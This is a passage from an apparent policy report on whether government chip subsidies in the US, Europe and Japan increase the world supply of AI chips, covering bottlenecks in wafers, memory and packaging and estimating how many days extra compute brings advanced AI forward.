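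Arizona adds more production if the main limit is land, electricity or skilled builders in Taiwan. TSMC already used about 8 percent of Taiwan's electricity in 2023, and a second large site lets it build more fabs at once. These limits will probably matter more over time, because equipment makers can expand their factories more easily than Taiwan can find land. But construction is slower in the United States, which reduces the benefit.

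Before the AI boom, the subsidies may have moved some leading-edge production rather than added to it. In 2022 and 2023, demand for phones and computers fell, and TSMC postponed part of its expansion in Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan, while construction in Arizona continued. TSMC attributed the delay to the market, and it later used the Kaohsiung site to make 2 nm chips. But a company with spare capacity has little need for another fab, so the first Arizona fab probably replaced some capacity that TSMC would have built in Taiwan a little later.

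### How much output did the subsidies add?

TSMC spent about $167 billion on plant and equipment worldwide from 2021 to 2025, according to its accounts, and plans to spend about $62 billion in 2026. The average forecast for 2027 among analysts surveyed by Bloomberg is $75 billion. If spending stays at that level through 2030, the total for 2021 to 2030 will be about $530 billion, a rough benchmark for the size of the subsidies.

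Suppose TSMC completes the first five Arizona fabs by 2030 at $22 billion each, or $110 billion in all. If every dollar qualified for the tax credit, at 25 percent for the first fab and 35 percent for the others, the calculation would be:

public support = $6.6bn + (0.25 × $22bn) + (0.35 × $88bn) = $43bn

This is at most about 8 percent of TSMC's worldwide investment over the decade, because land and some other costs do not qualify. Even if TSMC spent all of it on extra fabs, the increase would be less than 8 percent, since some of the money would have to cover the higher cost of building in America.

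TSMC did not need its grant to invest. At the end of September 2026 it had about $126 billion in cash and securities, nearly 20 times the grant. It decides how much to invest by forecasting what customers will buy, and has sent staff to check whether American data centres are on schedule and have enough power. For a company like this, a subsidy affects where it builds much more than how much it builds.

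The table shows how different assumptions would change the capacity TSMC adds over the decade. The figures are based on building costs 30 percent higher in Arizona than in Taiwan, so $110 billion spent in Arizona buys what about $85 billion would buy in Taiwan.

| Assumption | Change in the capacity TSMC adds worldwide |
|---|---|
| TSMC keeps its total budget fixed and does not reinvest the subsidies | −5% |
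| TSMC spends just enough extra to cover the higher American costs | 0 |
| One-tenth of the Arizona capacity is additional | +2% |
| One-quarter of the Arizona capacity is additional | +4% |

The first case assumes a fixed budget, which is too pessimistic for the years since 2024 because TSMC has been raising its budget. The last case holds only if limits on building in Taiwan matter a great deal. A gain of between zero and 2 percent seems most likely, though there is no direct data on what TSMC would have built without the subsidies. The effect on the whole leading-edge industry also depends on Intel and Samsung. Their US projects could add more per public dollar than TSMC's because both companies had weaker foundry businesses, but their main difficulty has been finding customers.

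Additionality is much higher within the United States than worldwide. TSMC made none of its leading-edge chips in the country before its first Arizona fab. The company said in 2025 that Arizona would eventually have about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nm and below. That would greatly improve the country's access to chips, even if world production hardly changed.

### Can job figures show whether output grew?

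The two main statistical studies of the CHIPS Act measure jobs rather than wafer production. In *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2026) used quarterly payroll records to compare counties that already had chip facilities with counties that had other high-tech industries. Because most of the act's money was for fabs, they also compared counties that had fabs with counties whose chip facilities did other work.

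In each case, Erten and colleagues estimated how much more employment grew in the first group than in the second. The first comparison implies 110 additional chip jobs per county and the second 180. By their rough calculations, this amounts to about 15,000–16,000 chip jobs nationwide, plus 15,000–30,000 in related industries. They also found more construction jobs, but mixed evidence on local economic output and on jobs at suppliers.

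Hiring began to rise in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill, so companies seem to have hired, as well as built, in expectation of subsidies. But a worldwide chip shortage that year also gave fabs a reason to hire. Comparing fabs with other chip facilities can separate the two effects only if the shortage affected both in the same way, and fabs probably had more to gain from it.

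Wu and Liu studied Maricopa County, Arizona, in more detail. The county includes Phoenix, TSMC's new site and Intel's Arizona fabs, and the two companies have promised to invest about $300 billion there. For each industry, Wu and Liu chose 40 counties with similar employment, excluding Maricopa's neighbours and places with large chip projects of their own. They weighted these counties so that their average employment tracked Maricopa's as closely as possible before TSMC broke ground in April 2021. Their estimate of the effect is the gap between Maricopa's employment and the weighted average after that date.

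| Industry in Maricopa County | Average effect, April 2021 to end of 2025 | Effect in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | No measurable change | 1,300 fewer jobs |
| Construction | 9,700 more jobs | 14,900 more jobs |
| Eight supplier industries | 7,100 more jobs | 11,600 more jobs |

The loss of 1,300 chip jobs is not statistically significant. TSMC employed more than 3,000 people in Arizona by early 2025, but Intel was cutting its workforce there. Wu and Liu cannot say whether competition from the new fabs contributed to Intel's cuts. If it did, some of the subsidised production would have replaced other production in the same county.

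More than 80 percent of the supplier jobs were in wholesale trade and technical services, not manufacturing. Arizona's imports of chemicals, metal products and machinery from Taiwan also rose compared with those of other states. Both findings are consistent with the fab still depending on its Taiwanese suppliers, which have little reason to open factories in Arizona until the site is much larger.

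These estimates are less certain than the construction figures may suggest. Wu and Liu had only one county to study, so they repeated the analysis as if each comparison county had received the investment and checked how often a similar gap appeared by chance. This test showed a clear increase in only four of the eight supplier industries, and a stricter test left just one. The pandemic recovery could also have affected Phoenix differently from other places, though Wu and Liu found no sign that remote work or population growth explained the main results.

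They put the federal cost at about $550,000 per job for grants alone, or close to $1 million with tax credits. Earlier studies of government stimulus spending found $22,000–125,000 per job. The figure for grants is probably too high, because it seems to include all of Intel's award, part of which was for Ohio, Oregon and New Mexico. It should also fall as more fabs open. But chip factories will always be an expensive way to create jobs. TSMC expects its completed site to employ 18,000 people, which is almost $15 million of investment per worker.

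None of these figures can show whether the world made more chips. Building a fab in Phoenix takes the same number of construction workers whether it adds to TSMC's capacity or replaces a fab in Taiwan. Both studies compare American counties with one another, so any jobs or wafers that Taiwan lost would not appear in the results. Chip employment is also a poor guide to local output. In Maricopa County, it did not measurably change while two large fabs began production.

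### Why Europe added so little at the leading edge

The European Union aims to make 20 percent of the world's chips, by value, by 2030. Its share could rise just because production moved there or factories closed elsewhere.

Europe will almost certainly miss the target. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's financial watchdog, reported in April 2025 that the Commission itself forecast a rise from 9.8 percent in 2022 to only 11.7 percent in 2030. The auditors found that the Commission controlled just 5 percent of the €86 billion it expected the act to bring in by 2030. The rest depended on national governments and companies, over which the Commission had little influence.

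Germany's attempt to attract Intel would have done the most for leading-edge production. Intel planned to build two fabs in Magdeburg for €30 billion, with the German government paying about €9.9 billion, a third of the cost. Intel postponed the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, a few months after delaying its Ohio project for lack of demand. If Germany had offered enough to save Magdeburg, Intel might have cut back further in Ohio, and the two governments would have paid mainly to decide where the same chips were made.

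TSMC's project in Dresden has gone ahead, with Bosch, Infineon and NXP as partners and €5 billion in German aid. The fab is due to open in 2027 and will make chips at 28/22 nm and 16/12 nm, mainly for cars and industrial equipment. These processes are too old for leading AI processors. The fab could help AI indirectly if it lets TSMC close older production lines in Taiwan and use their staff and space for more advanced work. According to the Congressional Research Service, TSMC reportedly plans to make fewer older chips because demand for newer ones is growing.

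Europe has one factory close to the leading edge, Intel's fab in Leixlip, Ireland. It began making chips with EUV in September 2023, but Intel had built most of it before the European act became law. In September 2025, all 27 EU governments called for a second act, and the proposed revision is under discussion. Support for chip design could give Europe more companies that need advanced processors, but they would still have to buy most of those processors from fabs outside Europe.

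### Japan's two bets

Japan paid TSMC to build a chip factory in Kumamoto and is paying a new Japanese company, Rapidus, to develop its own 2 nm process. Japanese companies had stopped trying to make the most advanced processors when the leading edge was around 40 nm, so both projects aim to revive an industry that had largely disappeared.

TSMC's first Kumamoto fab opened in December 2024, less than three years after construction began, with up to ¥476 billion in support from the Japanese government. Like the Dresden fab, it makes older types of chip for cameras and cars, so it adds nothing directly to the supply of AI processors.

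TSMC first planned its second Kumamoto fab for processes around 6 nm, with up to ¥732 billion in support from Japan, but now intends to make 3 nm chips there from 2028, using a process suitable for AI chips. TSMC changed the plan during the AI boom, well after Japan had agreed to the subsidy, so demand probably explains the change. The subsidy may still have been necessary for TSMC to have a site ready in Japan. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the first fab helped prepare for the second by giving TSMC working relationships with local suppliers and encouraging nearby colleges to train staff. If so, subsidising an older process can eventually lead to leading-edge production.

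TSMC might have built Kumamoto's 3 nm capacity in Taiwan instead, as it might have with Arizona's. Kumamoto has some advantages for adding to total production, because Japan has many equipment and materials makers and the first fab there met its schedule. But 3 nm production in Kumamoto needs the same scarce machines as every other TSMC fab.

Rapidus depends far more on the government. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, invested only ¥7.3 billion when it began in 2022. By 2025 the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion. Private companies added about ¥168 billion in early 2026, a small fraction of the ¥5 trillion or more that Rapidus says it needs. Almost nobody thinks private investors would have funded Rapidus without the government, so nearly all of its investment is additional for Japan.

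IBM supplied the 2 nm technology and trained Rapidus's engineers at its research site in Albany, New York. Rapidus installed its first EUV machine in Hokkaido in December 2024 and showed working 2 nm transistors in July 2025. That was fast for a new company, but Rapidus still has much to do before its factory is profitable. IBM has never mass-produced chips with this technology, so Rapidus has to learn for itself how to get enough good chips from each wafer. South Korea and Taiwan also began with foreign technology, but they started with simpler processes and took many years to reach the leading edge.

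Rapidus plans to begin volume production in 2027, about two years after TSMC introduced its own 2 nm process. Tenstorrent, a designer of AI chips, and Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, have agreed to work with Rapidus. If Rapidus succeeds, AI developers would gain a source of leading-edge chips that would not exist without public money. But if its EUV machines would otherwise have gone to TSMC or Samsung, world output would rise by less than Rapidus produces.

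Rapidus's early production will also be small. The company has reportedly planned for about 25,000 wafers a month once its first factory is fully running, roughly the capacity of a single TSMC fab. TSMC expects to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027.

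## What limits the supply of AI chips, and do subsidies ease it?

More leading-edge wafers lead to more AI chips only if memory makers and packaging plants can keep up. In 2026 wafers, memory and packaging were all scarce. US subsidies support new plants for all three, but most of the packaging and memory plants will open in 2028 or later. Some of their owners already have far more money than the subsidies provide. Governments could probably do more to increase supply by sharing the risk that demand for AI chips will fall.

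### Chips overtook electricity as the main limit

In 2024 and 2025 AI companies most often ran short of electricity for their data centres. By early 2026 chip production was limiting them more, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS cites research by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, showing that investment by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023. Five big technology companies planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026. Rental prices also point to a shortage. Older chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones appear, but Nvidia's H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than several years earlier.

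Chipmakers have since pushed back the date when they expect the shortage to end. In April, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said supply would meet demand in 2027. By October, TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, even after allowing for data centres' power supply and customers' finances (박, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, 2026). SK Hynix expected HBM to stay scarce through 2027 (Asia Business Daily, *SK Hynix*, 2025). A year later, it expected the memory shortage to last through 2030 (MarketWatch, *SK Hynix delivered on third-quarter results*, 2026).

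The table compares the main constraints. The HBM figure comes from 董 (2026), *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会：DRAM和HBM产能售罄至2029年*, a Chinese account of SK Hynix's October investor call. The delivery time for packaging machines comes from Chen (2026), *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. The descriptions of the wafer and packaging shortages come from CNAS.

| Input | Size of the shortage | Time needed to expand | Main suppliers |
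|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | Demand about three times TSMC's capacity in November 2025 | Two to four years for a fab | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind |
| Advanced packaging | Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from 4 million AI chips to 3 million | At least seven to nine months for machines, plus any building work | TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel |
| HBM | Customers want more than twice what SK Hynix can supply | Several years for a new memory fab | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
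| Chipmaking machines | No reliable figure | Varies by machine, often a year or more | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron |
| Electricity | Varies by site and company | Often several years for a grid connection | Local utilities and makers of turbines and transformers |

The figures for wafers and HBM are probably too high, because they depend on what customers say they want. Two chip designers competing to supply the same data centre may both order chips for it. Wei said in July, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), that he believed each customer, but added, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." An analyst on the call assumed that demand for chips at 3 nm and below was 30–50 percent above supply, far less than the threefold gap of November. Wei said only that the gap was "very big".

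### Why the scarcest input sets the limit

Each finished AI chip needs processor dies, HBM and packaging in fixed amounts, at least in the short run:

AI chips finished = the smallest number that the processors, the HBM or the packaging capacity allows

Suppose each AI chip needs eight stacks of HBM, and that in one year chipmakers can produce enough processors for 10 million chips, enough HBM for 9 million (72 million stacks) and enough packaging for 9.5 million. The industry can then finish only 9 million chips. Making 10 percent more processor wafers would add no finished chips, while 10 percent more HBM would add half a million, or about 6 percent, before packaging became the limit.

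Chip designers can sometimes use less of the scarce input in each chip. Some of SK Hynix's customers are considering HBM stacks with eight layers of memory instead of 12, to build more AI chips from a limited supply. The same number of memory dies would make 50 percent more stacks. In the example, there would then be enough HBM for 13.5 million AI chips, but packaging would still limit output to 9.5 million. Each chip would also have less memory, although SK Hynix expects denser dies to make up much of the loss.

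### Wafers and packaging

AI chip designers used to get more wafers by outbidding phone makers for TSMC's existing capacity, but phone makers now have little left to give up. 张 reports that in the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, provided 68 percent of TSMC's revenue and smartphones provided 21 percent. If revenue is a fair guide to capacity, TSMC could raise output for high-performance computing by about 31 percent if it stopped making phone chips, but only once. By comparison, CNAS reports that the computing power of the AI chips produced each year has been more than tripling.

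TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10 percent a year. Its 3 nm lines ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 but have run at or above their planned capacity since the end of that year, partly because TSMC has delayed maintenance. It cannot put off maintenance forever, so further growth depends mainly on new fabs, converted production lines and better chip designs.

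Packaging was the main limit in 2023. CNAS described it as less of a problem by May 2026, but in July Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth. He welcomed competition from Intel because TSMC could sell more wafers if another company packaged them. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips, was still in short supply in September.

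Packaging may still recover sooner than wafer production, because companies can add packaging lines faster than they can build fabs. TSMC reportedly plans to package at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, it was also considering raising its packaging prices by 20 percent, which would encourage customers to try other suppliers.

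### Why memory is hard to expand

Each gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so memory makers produce less memory overall when they switch production lines to HBM. Data centres need both, and AI already accounts for most DRAM demand. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 percent in 2025. Memory makers used to raise output by fitting more memory onto each wafer, but this progress has largely stalled over the past decade, so they now need more fabs to raise output further.

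SK Hynix's operating profit reached 80 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about 59 percent at TSMC. Memory makers have let prices rise much further than TSMC, which Wei says has chosen not to raise its prices four- or fivefold. SK Hynix's higher margin therefore doesn't prove that memory is scarcer than wafers.

SK Hynix plans to bring its new M15X fab in South Korea to full capacity by the end of 2026, mainly to make HBM4, the newest type of high-bandwidth memory. 杨 (2026), in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*, reports that the company still expects demand to exceed supply until 2030, partly because new plants take a long time to build.

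### Machines and electricity

TSMC said in July that it expected no bottlenecks in its expansion, but in October it described the supply of chipmaking machines as tight. Both can be true because TSMC orders machines well in advance, so a shortage is more likely to hold back its competitors or any extra fabs it decides to build at short notice. TSMC also said in July that it was short of machines to test finished chips.

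Electricity limits some companies more than others. Microsoft was still most concerned about power in late 2025, while OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that chips had become their main problem. An AI chip uses roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, so a one-gigawatt data centre can run about 500,000 of them, and any extra chips would sit unused without more power.

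SK Hynix says that cloud companies have more than doubled their secured power capacity in a year. The company benefits when investors believe its customers are ready to buy, but TSMC came to a similar conclusion after checking American data centres itself. Power could become the main limit again if chip production grows faster than companies can connect new sites. CNAS points out that the two limits also affect each other. A company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

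Better chip technology would help with a power shortage, unlike extra factories. TSMC expects its A14 process, due in 2028, to use 25–30 percent less power than its 2 nm process at the same speed. A processor could then do about 33–43 percent more calculations with the same electricity. The gain for a whole data centre would be smaller, because memory and networking also use power.

### What the US is paying for in packaging and memory

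The award sizes come from the Congressional Research Service, as do the dates for Amkor and for Micron's New York fab. The dates for Indiana and Idaho are from company announcements in 2024 and 2025.

| Project | Public support | Main product | Expected start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amkor, Arizona | $407m | Advanced packaging | 2028, originally 2027 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | $958m, about half of it a loan | HBM stacks | Second half of 2028 |
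| Micron, several states | $6.4bn | DRAM, including for HBM | Mid-2027 in Idaho; third quarter of 2030 in New York, originally 2028 |

Amkor's plant could help most directly with the packaging shortage. TSMC agreed in 2024 to use it for chips made in Arizona, which otherwise have to go to Asia for advanced packaging. But TSMC is expanding its own packaging quickly, so Amkor's plant may open after the worst of the shortage. Intel's federal award also covered a packaging site in New Mexico that opened in early 2024. That site could help sooner, but Intel finished it before receiving the award.

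SK Hynix's Indiana plant will stack and package memory dies made elsewhere. It can increase the supply of HBM only if the company has enough dies. Micron's new fabs will do more to ease the shortage of memory wafers because they will make dies.

Amkor and SK Hynix received less than 3 percent of the US grants for factories. Larger grants might not have increased output much, because some suppliers have plenty of money. SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won (about $75 billion) to shareholders for 2026 (Nam 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). That is nearly 80 times its entire US support package. The subsidy may have influenced its decision to build in Indiana, but the company did not need the money to expand.

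### How much money goes to older chips?

About 10 percent of the US factory grants, or $3 billion, went to projects for current and older kinds of chip. Japan's government support for TSMC's two Kumamoto fabs and Rapidus comes to about ¥2.9 trillion, of which 16 percent is for the Kumamoto fab that makes older chips. All of Germany's €5 billion for TSMC's Dresden fab supports older processes. Together these programmes are worth about $55 billion, and roughly a fifth of that is for older chips.

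The worldwide share is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out China and India, where much of the new capacity is for older chips. But some of this money is relevant to AI. Wei said in July that power-management chips, which control the electricity supply inside a server, were scarce because of AI data centres. Factories make them with very old processes, some at 90 nm or larger. Texas Instruments, a leading maker of these chips, received $1.6 billion of the US money.

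Some subsidies for advanced chips do little for AI. Intel's award equals about two-fifths of the US grants for leading-edge logic chips, but the company mostly makes processors for personal computers and ordinary servers. These servers are becoming more useful for AI because AI agents rely on general-purpose processors for tasks such as browsing the web. However, these processors still cannot replace the specialised chips used to train large models.

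### Why suppliers expand cautiously

Chipmakers remember the glut that followed the 2021 shortage. To make sure they got enough chips, customers had ordered more than they needed, and manufacturers expanded to meet those orders. When demand fell short, the manufacturers were left with unused capacity and heavy losses. Memory makers have been through many such cycles. More than 20 companies made memory chips on a significant scale in the 1990s, but only three large ones remain.

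TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had set off a surge in AI spending. A fab takes two to four years to build, so those decisions help explain the shortage in 2026. The US government made its first awards in late 2024. If it had paid memory makers earlier, while they were losing money and cutting investment, it might have brought forward some of the capacity that AI companies now need. But few people foresaw how much they would need, and a larger 3 nm fab would still have had spare capacity in early 2025.

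Suppliers are investing much more now, but SK Hynix is still trying to avoid building too much. It is building the shells of new fabs early, then opening the clean rooms in stages and installing machines as demand grows (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판"*). This lets it respond faster if demand stays high, without paying for all the machines in advance.

### Who takes the risk if demand falls?

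Customers have begun to take on some of the risk. SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 of them, including large cloud companies. The agreements usually last five years, set a price range and require deposits. Those signed so far cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*, describes the memory industry as moving, at least for now, from its usual boom and bust towards steadier contract business.

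A purchase commitment is only as reliable as the customer's ability to pay. If AI services earn less than expected, many customers could try to cancel or renegotiate at the same time. A deposit or prepayment protects the supplier better because the supplier already has the money. SK Hynix has not said how large its customers' deposits are, so it is hard to tell how much they protect it.

A government could offer stronger protection, since its ability to pay doesn't depend on the success of AI. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion and will earn back $30 billion if demand stays high or $10 billion if it falls, with equal odds. The table compares a construction grant with a guarantee that pays out only if demand falls.

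| Public support | Result if demand stays high | Result if demand falls | Average cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10bn profit | $10bn loss | – |
| $2bn construction grant | $12bn profit | $8bn loss | $2bn |
| $4bn guarantee | $10bn profit | $6bn loss | $2bn |

The grant and the guarantee cost the government the same on average, but the guarantee reduces the company's loss by twice as much as the grant does. A company worried about surviving a slump would therefore be more likely to build with the guarantee. The government could provide one by, for example, promising to buy some of the fab's output at a minimum price. The main US grants and the tax credit instead help pay for construction, regardless of later demand.

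Guarantees have serious drawbacks too. The government might have to pay many companies at once during a slump, and companies might build too much if taxpayers covered most of their losses. A guarantee would also help less if a supplier already had strong contracts with customers. It would probably have made the most difference in 2023, before those customers were offering long commitments.

### The fall in AI shares

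In October 2026, shares in Asian chipmakers fell sharply as investors worried about higher interest rates, calls to slow AI development and whether AI companies could keep paying for new data centres. 박 reports that Samsung, SK Hynix and Tokyo Electron were among those that fell on 15 October, the day TSMC announced its results. SK Hynix stopped considering a share sale for its storage subsidiary, Solidigm, partly because markets were unsettled.

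The largest suppliers have not cut their main investment plans. In October TSMC raised its 2026 sales forecast and kept its investment budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). SK Hynix said later that month that it would invest significantly more in 2027. On 23 November, while the market still had doubts about AI, senior TSMC executive Cliff Hou told a meeting called by Taiwan's premier that short-term swings had not changed the industry's growth. DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) reports that TSMC's advanced capacity was still short of demand.

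Hou was trying to reassure investors, so the spending plans are better evidence than the speech. But companies can change those plans. A long fall in share prices would make it harder for AI companies to raise money for chips. Suppliers might then postpone new fabs, which would cause another shortage a few years later if demand recovered.

### Will the subsidised plants open in time?

If SK Hynix is right that memory will stay scarce through 2030, the Idaho and Indiana plants will open during the shortage. Micron's Idaho fab looks most useful, because it should open first and will make the memory dies that HBM needs. The New York fab, due in the third quarter of 2030, could easily come too late to help.

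The shortage could also end much sooner. SK Hynix moved its expected end date by three years within a year, so its forecasts are not very reliable. Suppliers around the world are expanding at the same time, as they did before earlier slumps. Plants that opened during a slump would still make chips cheaper for AI developers, but low prices could lead other chipmakers to cancel their projects.

Even if the timing is good, the effect on world supply is likely to be small. If subsidised American plants provided 10 percent of the world's HBM in 2030, and a fifth of their output would not otherwise have existed anywhere, world HBM supply would be about 2 percent higher. The number of AI chips would rise by the same percentage only if HBM were still the scarcest input and wafer and packaging plants had enough spare capacity to use all the extra HBM.

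## How much sooner would advanced AI arrive with more chips?

If chip supply keeps growing at its current rate, 2 percent more AI chips would bring advanced AI forward by about a week, because the world would reach the same total about eight days later without the extra chips. The gain would be larger if growth slowed, and close to zero if advanced AI arrived before the subsidised fabs opened.

### Turning extra chips into time

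Suppose the world's compute grows by a factor of g each year, and a subsidy permanently raises it by a fraction x. After t years, compute is g^t times its starting level without the subsidy and (1 + x) × g^t times with it. The subsidy's head start is the time that ordinary growth would take to add the same fraction:

years gained = ln(1 + x) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If compute quadruples every year, a 10 percent increase in compute brings advanced AI 0.0953 ÷ 1.386 = 0.069 years sooner, or 25 days. If compute grows by 50 percent each year, the same increase brings it 86 days sooner. The gain is the same whether advanced AI is two years away or ten, as long as the growth rate doesn't change.

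The table applies the formula to recent growth rates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| What is growing | Growth per year | Gain from 2% more | Gain from 10% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× | 4 days | 22 days |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2023–25 | About 4× | 5 days | 25 days |
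| World stock of AI compute, 2025 | About 3× | 7 days | 32 days |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 8 days | 38 days |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 18 days | 87 days |

The last row shows roughly what would happen if companies stopped increasing their spending on AI chips. The computing power they bought each year would then grow only as fast as chips' performance per dollar.

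The fivefold growth in the first row probably can't last, because some of it comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Growth would then fall to about 3.6-fold (5 ÷ 1.4) unless developers added chips faster. At that rate, a 10 percent increase would save 27 days instead of 22.

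A new fab also raises the world's stock of chips only gradually. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips make up 60 percent of all those ever sold (1 − 1/2.5). A fab that raises sales by 2 percent therefore raises the stock by 1.2 percent after one year and 1.7 percent after two.

### Would leading developers get the extra chips?

Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. OpenAI used 10–15 percent. The compute that the five didn't use ran smaller companies' models, social media recommendation systems, and many other services.

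Leading developers can therefore grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips, even if chipmakers produce no more than planned. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* splits the expected growth of the leading company's compute into two parts:

3.4× a year = 2.25× from world supply × 1.5× from a rising share

A chips act directly affects only the first part. Some of the extra chips would go to buyers who could not afford any at the old price, and leading developers would benefit mainly from the lower price. If chip prices fell by 2 percent, a developer with a fixed budget could buy about 2 percent more chips. A developer waiting for electricity or buildings might gain nothing.

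The world chip supply will matter more to the leading developers as their share grows. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) presents a faster forecast, from a conversation with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. In this view, the two companies can outbid other buyers because they earn more from each chip.

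Once the two companies have most of the chips, their compute can't keep growing much faster than the world's. If their growth slows from fourfold to threefold a year, 10 percent more compute would put them 32 days ahead instead of 25. They would also get a larger share of any extra chips. Most of the fabs that the chips acts support will open around the time the two companies could reach this point, so the subsidies may matter more to leading developers in 2030 than they do now.

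### How much progress comes from better algorithms?

Forecasters often multiply compute by the gains from better algorithms to get effective compute, the amount that would have been needed with older algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a simple estimate of its growth:

1.5 (better hardware) × 2.5 (more investment) × 3 (better algorithms) = 11.25 times a year

If algorithms would improve at the same rate with or without extra chips, the formula should use the combined growth rate of compute and algorithms. A 10 percent increase in compute would then bring advanced AI 14 days sooner. Using only the growth in compute, a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 a year, gives 26 days.

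The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. One estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is 3.22-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates as high as 10-fold. If compute grows 3.75-fold a year, the 10 percent increase would bring advanced AI 17 days sooner with 2-fold algorithmic progress and 10 days sooner with 10-fold progress.

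Compute seems to have mattered most for the best models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used a regression to divide differences in the models' scores on a broad knowledge and reasoning test among four causes: training compute, progress shared by all developers, each developer's own methods, and features of individual models. Compute explained 80–90 percent of the performance of the best models.

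The training compute of the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared algorithmic progress multiplied efficiency by 7.5. The algorithmic gains took about 20 months, a rate of three to four times a year, which is close to the other estimates. If compute accounts for 80–90 percent of progress, a 10 percent increase in compute would bring advanced AI 21–24 days sooner, near the top of the range.

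That figure may be out of date because the data end in early 2025, before most of the progress in AI agents. Mertens and colleagues also calculated each model's training compute from its size and the amount of text it learned from. This leaves out the compute models use to reason before answering and the compute developers used for experiments to find better methods.

### Do better algorithms need more chips?

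Experiments use far more compute than the training runs that produce finished models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. More chips could therefore lead to better algorithms as well as larger models.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take this idea to its limit. In their model, algorithms improve only through experiments:

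yearly improvement in A is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the algorithms and E is the compute available for experiments. A larger β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

If this model is right, the simple formula gives the correct answer without any adjustment for algorithms. Suppose all of a developer's compute rises by 10 percent when it is growing 3.75-fold a year. The developer can then do the training and experiments it would otherwise have done 26 days later. After a period of adjustment, its algorithms are also 26 days ahead. The values of λ and β affect how fast AI improves, but not how many days the extra chips save. The 14-day estimate assumes that algorithms don't depend on chips at all, so the actual figure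 is probably between 14 and 26 days.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for the higher end. An earlier study estimated that language model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with one improvement removed at a time and found that the improvements they tested together gave less than a tenfold gain.

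They then compared designs at different scales, testing the transformer, which is behind today's language models, against the older LSTM it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the better algorithm was worth more to developers with more compute. By extrapolating to larger models, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as compute grows. These were the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

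Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore come from growing compute. But the largest transformers in these experiments had about 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), thousands of times fewer than leading models, so the extrapolation could easily be wrong by a large factor.

### Can AI researchers make up for a lack of chips?

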